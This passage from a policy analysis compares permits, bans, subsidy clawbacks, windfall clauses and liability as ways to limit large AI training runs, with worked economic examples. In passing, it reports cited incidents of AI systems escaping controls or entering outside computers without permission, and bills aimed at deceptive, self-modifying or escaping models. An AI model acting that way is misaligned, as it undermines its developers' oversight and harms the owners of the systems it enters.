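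Permits can also limit the stock of computing hardware. In Plan A, a scenario describing policies the AI Futures Project hopes for, governments auction tradable permits to build chips and robots. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, quotes an American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, nearly 3,000 times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The limit on production would still allow fourfold growth a year, so it would slow the build-up of hardware but would not keep any training run small. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes the plan as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, because the government would share the permit revenue among citizens. It adds that companies would find this charge harder to evade than a later tax, since they would have to pay before building anything.

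### The EU's surplus permits

A cap doesn't restrain anyone if the government issues too many permits. In the EU's trial period, from 2005 to 2007, governments gave away nearly all the permits, and in 2005 they handed out about 4% more than companies needed to cover their emissions. When the first emissions reports revealed the surplus in April 2006, the price of trial-period permits fell from over €30 a tonne to about €15 in less than a week. Companies could not save these permits for the next period, and by March 2007 they were worthless.

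A longer-lasting surplus built up after the 2008 financial crisis. Since 2019 the EU has used a reserve that withholds permits from auctions when too many are in circulation and releases them when they are scarce. According to WAM's *EU reinforces stability, predictability of its carbon market* (2026), the EU had cancelled 3.2 billion surplus permits by the end of 2024.

Christoph treats this history as encouraging because regulators tightened the cap and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%. Some of that fall would have happened without the cap, because the recession that created the surplus also reduced emissions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Beyond Cap and Trade* is less positive about carbon markets as a group, because they cover about a quarter of the world's emissions but have not led to steep cuts.

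Over-allocation could be a worse problem for AI, because demand for very large training runs is harder to forecast than demand for electricity. A government that had relied on the earlier growth trend would by July 2026 have issued permits for a run five times as large as any known. Permits might then have cost almost nothing, and the cap would have left room for a sudden jump in the size of runs.

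A price floor would help. If the government refused to sell permits for less than $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, and compute turned out to be half as valuable as expected, the two developers would buy permits for only 4.7 × 10^26 of the 6 × 10^26 FLOP available. The permit system would then work like a tax when demand was low, while still capping compute when demand was high.

Governments often worry more about high prices. The EU's second carbon market, due to start in 2028, will cover fuel for buildings and road transport. Ministers have agreed to release up to 40 million extra permits, double the earlier number, when the price exceeds €45 a tonne, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028*. A similar rule for AI would allow more training just when developers wanted it most. That is reasonable if harm rises gradually, but it defeats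 the purpose of a cap meant to keep training below a dangerous level.

Politicians can also loosen a cap after it begins, just as they can lower a tax. On 20 October 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to let the EU carbon market's reserve hold 700 million permits, up from 400 million, before the excess is cancelled (Kefeli, 2026, *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold to*).

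### A market with few buyers

The EU market includes thousands of factories and power stations, and even there trading started badly. Power companies needed permits in 2005, but many companies with spare permits did not bother to sell, and some in Eastern Europe could not deliver them because their countries had not set up registries. This shortage of sellers helped push up the price before the crash.

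With three or four AI developers, one company's refusal to sell could stop the market from working. A developer might also buy permits it did not intend to use. In the earlier two-developer game, a developer earns $14 billion if it crosses the line alone and $6 billion if its rival also crosses. Once it has permits for its own run, it would therefore pay up to $8 billion to keep the remaining permits from its rival, although permits for a second run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost only about $1.1 billion at the earlier price. The rival would gain only $2 billion by crossing second, so it would lose the auction.

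Hoarding permits would reduce total training as long as the permits stayed unused, which might please a regulator who cared only about safety. But it would also let the richest developer shut out competitors by buying the permits they need. If permits never expired, that developer could save several years' worth for one enormous training run.

A government could limit how many permits each developer may hold and make them expire at the end of each period. In the two-developer example, a holding limit of 60% would restrict the large developer to 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The limit would have to count permits held by subsidiaries and close partners. It also could not be very low, because with only three developers, a limit of 30% each would leave a tenth of the permits without a buyer. Free permits based on past use would make the problem worse, since most would go to the developers that had already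 trained the largest models, and others would be encouraged to train more before the rules began.

### Does trading only move the danger?

In the two-developer example, trading left the total at 6 × 10^26 FLOP but raised the largest run from 3 × 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^26. This matters if one very large model is more dangerous than two smaller ones that use the same total compute. The developer that values compute most will buy the permits, and it may also be closest to a dangerous capability. Trading carbon dioxide permits doesn't raise this problem, because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it.

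The cap still reduces total compute below the nearly 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP that the two developers would use without any rule. But the trade reverses part of the reduction in the largest run. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, an extension of Weitzman's work, shows that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. This can hold even when the exchange rate between permits reflects the expected benefit of restricting each good, so a risk multiplier like Christoph's would not necessarily solve the problem.

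A ceiling on the size of each run would address the risk of a single dangerous run more directly. If no run could exceed 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the large developer would buy permits for only 10^26 FLOP from the smaller one, which would keep permits for 2 × 10^26. The permit price would fall to about $1.2 million per 10^24 FLOP because the large developer could not use more permits. The ceiling would then provide most of the protection against a single dangerous run, and a government could attach the same ceiling to a tax.

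## Can a law simply forbid training above a threshold?

A government can set a ceiling on training runs and sell no permits to exceed it. Such a ban is like a charge set so high that no developer finds a larger run worth paying for. But a ban also needs a penalty for those who break it, and if the penalty is a fine, a rich developer can treat it as a price. The strictest bill before the US Congress in 2026 adds prison sentences and the dissolution of companies.

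### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) lists it as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders is the first prominent American politician to call for banning it outright.

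A press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* says the bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. The ban would also apply to any system that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A model that equalled people in eight fields out of ten and beat them in two could have been illegal under the summary's wording but legal under the press release's.

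The bill's pause on "advanced" AI would stop work that developers do today. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed that threshold in 2023. The EU imposes duties on developers who reach the same threshold, but the bill would require them to stop.

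The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The pause would become a licensing system on a date nobody can predict. A president could prolong the pause by leaving the department's posts empty, and a president who opposed it would have a reason to fill them quickly.

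The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people or to modify its own functions. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems that display them, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. On Roll Call's reading, the ban could cover today's chatbots, which can already write a convincing lie when a user asks for one.

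People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and outsiders who acted recklessly. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The government could also seize assets and intellectual property connected with a violation, and order a company to disconnect or disable a dangerous system.

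### Stopping construction instead

Sanders had already introduced a bill aimed at computing stock in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), numbered S. 4214, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. It covers connected buildings and equipment under common ownership or control that meet either of two tests:

- Companies use the site to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define.
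- The site can draw more than 20 megawatts, and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid.

Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle has about 55 times the power capacity in the second test. If each H100 chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, a 20-megawatt site could power about 14,000 of them and would take around two years to complete a training run like Grok 4's.

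The halt would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would also need the consent of nearby communities and have to create union jobs. A law would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Technology companies that wanted to build again would therefore have to ask Congress for regulation.

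The moratorium would leave existing chips running. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used enough chips to complete about sixty training runs like Grok 4's in a year, if it used them for nothing else and matched xAI's efficiency. A single run using all of that capacity for a year would reach about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. If the compute used in the largest known run grew fivefold a year, it would reach that level in about two and a half years. Developers would feel the shortage sooner, because they also need chips to serve customers. Meanwhile, owners of existing data centres would profit from the scarcity, much as companies profit from free permits, and newcomers could not build their own.

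The bill sets no fine or prison term for building despite the moratorium, but it lets the Energy Secretary issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. A half-built data centre is harder to hide than a training run, so milder enforcement may be enough. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) argues that the halt would give democracy a chance to catch up, and reports that more than 100 American communities had already passed their own moratoriums.

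### Orders triggered by danger

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work on a model, including internal use, if that work "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring report. This power would apply only to developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP, but the Act would not ban models of any particular size. A developer that ignored an order could face the fines of up to $10 million a day mentioned earlier. At the maximum rate, fines for a single violation would exceed the assumed $3 billion gain after about 300 days.

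Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would grant a narrower power, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government could block a model only if there was an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one. Independent evaluators who found such a threat would have 72 hours to inform the department. AI companies could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

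Anthropic had recently lost access to two of its models under a different power. It said that US export controls halted access on 12 June 2026 and that it restored access on 1 July. Review by a judge would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but it would delay action against an imminent threat. Reporters called the draft's requirements high and noted that Anthropic would be subject to the law it had written.

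Neither power does much to discourage large runs in advance. If an order would wipe out the example model's entire $3.5 billion in revenue, the $500 million run would still be worthwhile unless the developer put the probability of an order above 86%. The powers do give the developer a reason to make the model safer, since each percentage point off that probability is worth $35 million. But if a model proves uncontrollable as soon as training ends, as MIRI fears, they may come too late.

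Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would apply at an even later stage. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents.

### A ban on self-improving models

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the Sanders–Casar bill, plans a ban based on a capability threshold. His Human Control Over AI Act would forbid models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, until Congress put federal safeguards in place. According to Crowell & Moring, employees who deployed unauthorised systems or disabled technical safeguards would face criminal penalties. The bill would also make it a crime to deploy AI models that result in the destruction of civilian populations.

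This threshold is closer to the feared danger than a count of operations, and it could cover a small model unusually good at AI research. But self-improvement comes in degrees. A model might write a tenth of its successor's code, or run most of the experiments while people choose the questions. Sanders and Casar claim in their press release that AI models can already automate research to build smarter AI, and on a broad reading Khanna's ban would apply to those models immediately.

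Like any capability threshold, the ban would also specify what a developer may not keep or use, but the developer would have to guess before training which runs to avoid.

### What prison and dissolution add

A company can reimburse an executive's fine, or pay executives more for taking a legal risk, but it cannot serve a prison sentence for them. Suppose an executive would gain $20 million from an illegal training run and would give up $100 million to avoid 20 years in prison. Under Becker's formula, the threat of prison deters the executive if the chance of conviction is above 20%. At a 20% chance of conviction, a fine on the company would have to exceed $15 billion to outweigh a $3 billion gain.

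The result changes for a founder who owns much of the company. If the illegal run would raise the value of the founder's shares by $1 billion, a prison sentence valued at $100 million would not deter them even if conviction were certain. Criminal liability also works better when it covers more people, since a large run needs many engineers and any of them could refuse to take part. Khanna's proposal would cover employees, while inside companies the prison terms in the Sanders–Casar bill would apply mainly to decision-makers.

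Dissolution takes away everything a company owns, including whatever it gained from the violation. It deters if

chance of dissolution × (company's value + private gain) > private gain.

The table uses a private gain of $3 billion and invented company values.

| Value of the company before the run | Chance of dissolution needed to deter |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 75% |
| $10 billion | 23% |
| $400 billion | 0.7% |

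A large company has so much to lose that even a small chance of dissolution outweighs the gain from breaking the law, but a start-up whose future depends on one model may take the risk. Fixed fines hurt start-ups most, so a law that combined them with dissolution could deter a wider range of developers than either penalty alone.

### Unclear lines and unused penalties

These calculations assume that courts would impose the penalty. Dissolving a leading AI company would put thousands of people out of work and cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, so prosecutors might hesitate to seek it. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in the Enron scandal, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. After the collapse, prosecutors made more use of agreements under which companies pay and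 reform without a conviction. If regulators caught every violator but courts dissolved only one in 200 of them, a violator's chance of being dissolved would be 0.5%, too low to deter even the $400 billion company in the table.

Dissolution also cannot be scaled to the offence, so a company that has already slightly exceeded the threshold has nothing more to lose by training a model a hundred times larger. Prison terms are more flexible, since 20 years is a maximum and a judge can give a shorter sentence for a smaller violation.

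Severe penalties can also stop lawful work if the legal limit is unclear. Suppose a company worth $400 billion has a model that would earn $300 million and is 99% likely to be legal. The 1% chance of dissolution is an expected loss of $4 billion, so the company would abandon the model. People who fear human extinction may welcome that margin of safety, but any useful work the abandoned models could have done would be lost. Casar himself has spoken of AI's potential for medical breakthroughs.

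The recklessness requirement would reduce this problem. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a substantial risk, so an executive who tested carefully and made an honest mistake would have a defence. But prosecutors would still have to show what the law forbade. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what is illegal, and Landes lists a legally defensible definition of superintelligence among the bill's main obstacles. The threshold of 10^25 operations is much easier to defend on this point, although lawyers could still argue about which operations count.

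### Support, opposition and the 2026 elections

Sanders's office cited incidents in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped controls or entered outside computers without permission to justify the bill. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games (Associated Press, in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026).

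President Trump takes the opposite view, telling the United Nations General Assembly the day before the bill appeared that "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Some people who share the sponsors' worries also have reservations. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Casar said that others, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

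The British non-profit ControlAI took a similar approach, drafting an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such private members' bills very rarely become law.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona soon renewed the call for a pause and a permanent ban. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also approved many local limits on data centres. Crowell & Moring report more than 40, while Landes gives about 33 out of roughly 45 measures. Landes says these voters worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure. Their votes are therefore better evidence of support for Sanders's data centre bill than for prison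 sentences over training runs.

The Sanders–Casar bill is still in committee and, like the FRONTIER Act, will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027. Its supporters could reintroduce it, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Some Democrats may also object to the bill's 20-year prison terms. For now, orders triggered by danger have broader support. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, and Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have worked with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a separate bill about catastrophic risks.

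## Can governments withhold or take back subsidies from developers who cross the line?

Many of the governments that might tax or ban very large training runs also help pay for the hardware. They could stop helping developers who cross a threshold, or make them repay what they have received. Legislatures can usually attach conditions to public money more easily than they can outlaw an activity, and no prosecutor has to prove a crime. But a developer can lose only as much as it received, and it can avoid the condition by turning the money down.

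### What the public contributes

In the United States, much of the support comes from the states. Broadband Breakfast's *States Reconsider Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026) reports that 38 states offer tax incentives to data centres. The main incentive is an exemption from sales tax on servers and other equipment. News From The States reports that 14 states do not disclose what these incentives cost them. The table gives figures for five that do.

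| State | Revenue given up in a year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $1.6 billion | Fiscal year 2025 |
| Ohio | About $1.6 billion | Year to mid-2026 |
| Texas | Over $1 billion | Fiscal year 2025 |
| Georgia | $474 million (state taxes only) | Fiscal year 2025 |
| Illinois | $370 million | Fourth year of the programme |

The Georgia figure is from the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' summary, *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025). The Ohio figure is from Route Fifty's *Ohio lawmakers introduce sweeping new data center legislation* (2026), and the figures for the other three are from Bloomberg Tax's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks Some States Are Balking*.

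Most of these programmes have cost far more than officials expected. Texas had forecast $130 million for 2025, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026). Georgia has since raised its projection for fiscal year 2026 to $2.5 billion, according to AutoInformed's *Data Center Tax Abatements Threaten State Budgets and You*, which summarises a report by the subsidy tracker Good Jobs First.

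The federal government helps companies buy equipment by letting them deduct the whole cost in the first year instead of over several years. Congress made this rule, called 100% bonus depreciation, permanent in 2025. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a company that bought $10 billion of servers would save $2.1 billion in tax at once. It would get most of that saving later anyway, so the benefit is having the money sooner. At an 8% interest rate, that is worth about $260 million compared with the ordinary five-year schedule.

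Companies can also claim a tax credit for research. In October 2026 a bipartisan group of House members asked the Treasury to examine reports that the credit was going to data-centre development, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026).

Chip factories receive larger grants. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for semiconductor manufacturing in the United States and created a tax credit that now covers 35% of a project's qualifying investment. These subsidies lower the price of compute only indirectly, since much of the money offsets the higher cost of building factories there.

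Land is harder to price. The Interior Department has pushed its land agency to list public land suitable for data centres, and in November 2026 Senate Republicans blocked a vote on Senator Ron Wyden's amendment to ban data centres on that land, according to Common Dreams' *Wyden Denounces Senate GOP for Blocking Effort to Ban Data Centers* (2026).

Some governments also pay for the computers themselves, and a government that controls a machine can refuse to run a job on it. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a research machine in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, which would need about five years to complete the example run. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" of around 100,000 chips each, and one gigafactory could complete the run in about 100 days.

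Some economists object to calling the tax rules subsidies. National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that other industries get the same sales-tax exemptions automatically. Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* calls bonus depreciation neutral treatment but accepts that the research credit is a subsidy. The label doesn't change what a developer pays when it loses a deduction. But if the exemption is ordinary tax treatment, withholding it from one kind of company amounts to a tax on that company's inputs, and the objections to a compute tax also apply to withholding the exemption.

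### How the CHIPS Act takes money back

The CHIPS Act shows how a clawback works. A company that accepts a grant signs an agreement not to expand chip manufacturing significantly in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. Commerce Department rules from 2023 generally treat an increase of more than 5% in a factory's capacity as a material expansion, but allow larger increases for older types of chip.

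The company must tell the department about a planned expansion in advance. Officials have 90 days to decide whether the expansion would break the agreement. If they decide it would, the company has 45 days to prove that it has dropped the plan. If the company goes ahead, it must repay the whole grant, however small the expansion.

A second rule requires a company to repay its full grant if it knowingly conducts joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", or licenses technology to one, in an area that raises national security concerns.

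The Commerce Department added its own profit-sharing condition to grants above $150 million. If a project earns much more than the company forecast, the government takes a share of the excess, up to 75% of the grant. A company with a $6 billion grant would owe at most $4.5 billion under this condition.

There appears to be no public case of the department recovering a grant under any of these conditions. Companies may be obeying them, since a firm with billions of dollars at stake has good reason to build elsewhere, or nobody may have tested them yet. In August 2025 the government swapped Intel's remaining grants for a roughly 10% stake in the company, and Intel said the deal removed the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion it had already received. An AI developer might likewise expect to negotiate its way out of a clawback, particularly if the government considered the company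 strategically important.

### Writing a condition for compute

None of these programmes ties support to the size of a training run, and some conditions favour larger projects. To qualify for Georgia's exemption, a data centre must meet a minimum level of investment and create a minimum number of jobs, so a small project may get nothing.

A compute condition could borrow much of its procedure from the CHIPS Act:

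- **Trigger.** The recipient, an affiliate or a customer trains a model above 10^26 FLOP without approval. The condition has to cover training anywhere, or a developer could use its subsidised cluster for experiments and do the large run on another.
- **Look-back period.** The duty to repay lasts five years from each supported purchase, because AI chips become outdated sooner than chip factories do. The government could also refuse support to applicants that crossed the line in the five years before they applied.
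- **Amount.** Full repayment creates a notch. Repayment of $1.5 million for each 10^24 FLOP above the line would create a kink instead. A developer that had received $600 million would repay $150 million after a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and all of it after the example run.
- **Appeal.** The developer declares a large run before starting, and officials have 90 days to object. If it trains anyway, it pays the disputed sum into a held account while an independent tribunal decides, so that it gains nothing by dragging out the case.

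Governments could add compute conditions to new subsidies more easily than to existing ones. Google, Meta and Amazon each have agreements with Ohio worth roughly $600 million over 40 years, according to WOWO's *Ohio Sen. Bernie Moreno Calls for End to Data Center Tax Subsidies*. If Ohio added a compute condition to those agreements now, the companies could argue that it had broken its contracts.

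### The Warner and Wyden proposals

In 2026, two Democratic senators each proposed cutting federal tax benefits for data centres. They want to protect electricity customers, communities and workers, and neither proposal ties the cuts to how much compute a developer uses for training.

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S. 5054; U.S. Senate, 2026) on 21 July. The bill would deny bonus depreciation to a data centre if at least 20% of it is used for AI. An owner could keep the benefit by earning a Gold or Platinum rating under LEED, a certification scheme for green buildings. Operators of sites that demand 25 megawatts or more would have to report their electricity and water use, and could be fined up to $100,000 a day for knowingly failing to do so. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) says the added tax revenue would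 go to a fund for retraining workers.

Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026), in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion between 2027 and 2036, with a range of $17.5 billion to about $46.5 billion depending on how many data centres count as AI centres and how many earn the rating. In their main estimate, the bill would lose money from 2034, as companies took the deductions it had made them postpone. They estimate the long-run loss to the economy at less than 0.05%.

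Wyden's plan goes further. Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), a white paper from August, would end three benefits for new data centres:

- Bonus depreciation.
- Tax breaks for investing in "Opportunity Zones", which are designated poorer areas.
- The favourable treatment of rent paid to real estate investment trusts, companies that own property and pass most of their income to shareholders.

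It would also create an excise tax on data-centre operators' gross receipts, at a "low single-digit rate". A later draft bill adds the research credit to the list and limits the rule on property trusts to those that are mainly privately held. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) notes that the draft does not specify the tax rate, but would make it higher for centres that the largest cloud companies use.

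A company that trains a model in its own data centre has no receipts from the work to tax, so the white paper would estimate a minimum level of receipts for the largest operators, based on their costs and a profit margin. At an assumed rate of 3%, the example run would add about $15 million in tax if its receipts were valued at $500 million, the cost of renting the chips. Warner's bill would cost the developer nothing if it trained the model in a Gold-rated building. The white paper predicts that its proposals "will not end data center development".

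Wyden is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027, and some Republicans also want to cut these benefits. Mayer Brown thinks Congress is unlikely to pass the proposals on their own but could add them to bills it has to pass, such as one on highway funding or the debt limit. If Congress rewrote these benefits, it could add a compute condition using Warner's basic design, in which a company keeps a deduction only if it holds a certificate.

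### A subsidy and a charge on the same cluster

If a government taxed large runs but exempted the hardware, the exemption would counteract the tax. Suppose a state exempts a $10 billion cluster from a 6% sales tax, saving the developer a one-time $600 million, and the federal government collects the $400 million flat compute tax described earlier on each example run. The table combines the two amounts, with and without a clawback of the whole exemption after the first run.

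| Example runs trained on the cluster | Without a clawback | With a clawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | $600 million ahead | $600 million ahead |
| One | $200 million ahead | $400 million behind |
| Two | $200 million behind | $800 million behind |
| Five | $1.4 billion behind | $2 billion behind |

Without a clawback, a developer that trains one such model still ends up $200 million ahead. The exemption and the tax would not cancel out even if they were the same size, because they affect different decisions. The exemption makes it cheaper to build a larger cluster. Once the cluster is built, the developer keeps that money whatever it trains, so only the tax affects its decision about the next run. If each H100-equivalent costs $40,000, including servers and networking, a $10 billion cluster could finish the example run in about six weeks, so its owner would have to decide many times whether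 to do another.

The clawback raises the cost of the first run from $400 million to $1 billion but doesn't change the cost of the second. The $1 billion is still a third of the $3 billion private gain assumed earlier. Repaying a 6% exemption would match that gain on its own only if the developer had bought $50 billion of exempt equipment, or $100 billion if its chance of being caught were 50%. Some of the largest companies buy on that scale, so a clawback covering all of a company's exemptions could be a serious penalty. Unlike a fixed fine, it would also increase with the amount a company had bought.

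Virginia already subsidises and taxes the same data centres. Since July 2026 it has charged them 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, and it can keep up to $600 million a year from the tax, according to Techstrong IT. That maximum is less than half what its sales-tax exemption cost in fiscal year 2025. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the example run would use about 340 million kilowatt-hours, and the tax on it would be less than $4 million.

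### Developers who don't need the money

A developer that expects to gain $3 billion from a large run can refuse a $600 million exemption and go ahead with the run. Some companies already have other reasons to refuse. AP reported in November 2026 that large technology companies facing local opposition were promising to take fewer subsidies.

Evidence from Georgia also suggests that the exemption changes few decisions. Researchers at the University of Georgia estimated that 70% of the state's data centres would exist without it. The other 30% might have been built in another state, so the exemption probably has an even smaller effect on the country's total computing.

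Repealing the exemptions would avoid the problem of refusal, and at least nine states considered doing so in early 2026. Repeal would raise the price of equipment by about 6% for every buyer, including a hospital company that never trains a large model. It would also leave the government with no future exemptions to withhold. Repeal is the simpler way to save money, but a conditional exemption is more useful for discouraging only large training runs, provided that developers still want it.

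### When the landlord gets the subsidy

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so much of the support goes to the hardware's owners. If Anthropic trained above the line in Amazon's Indiana data centre, a clawback would require Amazon to repay the centre's exemption.

Taking back a tax benefit from Amazon could still work if Amazon passed the cost on. Its rental contract could require Anthropic to cover any lost tax benefit, or forbid training runs above the threshold without approval. Amazon would then have a reason to watch how customers use its chips. But a small customer might be unable to pay, and a cloud company that owned shares in the developer might prefer to repay the tax benefit and share in the model's profits.

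Ownership can also be split within one building. The Cato Institute explains that a property trust can own the shell, cooling plant and power equipment while a tenant owns the servers. Each owner would have its own tax benefits, so a clawback that named only one owner would not recover the other's.

Wyden's white paper has rules that a compute condition could copy. They would apply the minimum-receipts calculation to a data centre if a customer uses more than half of its capacity and spends at least $2 billion a year on data-centre services. They would also cover large companies that control a centre through loans or guarantees without owning it.

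### States that compete for data centres

A state that adopted a compute condition alone might lose investment to a state that didn't. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours simpler taxes, calculated the tax bill for a hypothetical $1 billion data centre in 12 places and concluded that taxes can matter a great deal in choosing a location. Each state therefore has a reason to leave the condition out, even if they would all prefer a common rule.

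Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, has proposed the RECLAIM Act, which would impose a federal tax on large AI data centres equal to 100% of any incentive they receive from state and local governments. States could keep offering incentives, but the companies would gain nothing from them.

Congress could adapt this idea by charging the 100% tax only to developers that train above a threshold. A developer with $100 billion of equipment exempt from sales tax in ten states, at an average rate of 6%, would then owe $6 billion at once, twice the assumed private gain. No state could undercut the rule by offering a better deal, but other countries could still compete for the developer.

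### Taking back profits

A government could also wait and take a share of the profits if a model turned out to be extremely valuable. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies voluntarily commit in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The proposal measures profits as a share of the world's economic output, and the fraction given away rises in steps, like income tax brackets.

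The clause is meant to spread the benefits of AI and would do little to discourage training. If it took effect at 1% of world output, it would apply only to annual profits above about $1 trillion. The developer would owe nothing on the example run's $3.5 billion in revenue.

A developer hoping for a windfall would still go ahead with the run. Suppose it sees a 20% chance of earning $2 trillion and has promised half of everything above $1 trillion. Its expected profit falls from $400 billion to $300 billion, which is still 600 times the cost of the run. Gordon and Patel argue more generally that taxing a true windfall does not discourage the investment behind it, but that such profits are hard to capture in today's tax system.

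A government can weaken a race by taking nearly all of what the winner gains by being first. In the two-developer game, crossing alone raises a developer's payoff from $10 billion to $14 billion. If the government took everything above $10 billion, a developer would gain nothing by crossing alone, so both might hold back. But if one expected the other to cross, it would still cross, because that would raise its payoff from $4 billion to $6 billion. If the government took only half of the excess, crossing alone would pay $12 billion and both would cross as before.

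A company can also drop a voluntary promise before the profits arrive. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it reorganised in 2025.

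## Could liability, insurance or deposits discourage large training runs?

A developer can turn down a subsidy, but it cannot opt out of being sued. If courts make a developer pay for the harm its models do, it has to count that harm as a cost of training, as it would under a corrective tax. The government does not have to set a rate in advance, because the developer makes its own estimate of the risk and a court measures the damage afterwards. On average, the developer expects to pay

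expected liability = chance of harm × chance that victims win and collect × damages.

Suppose the example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP has a 10% chance of causing $20 billion of damage, and victims would certainly win full compensation. The expected liability is $2 billion, which is less than the assumed private gain of $3 billion, so the developer would go ahead. It would also pay up to $1 billion for a safety measure that halved the risk. If the damage were $40 billion, the expected liability would be $4 billion, and the developer would not train the model unless it could make the model safer.

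### Negligence and strict liability

Keith (2026), in *Panel*, says that to win a negligence case, victims generally have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused a legally recognised injury. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite.

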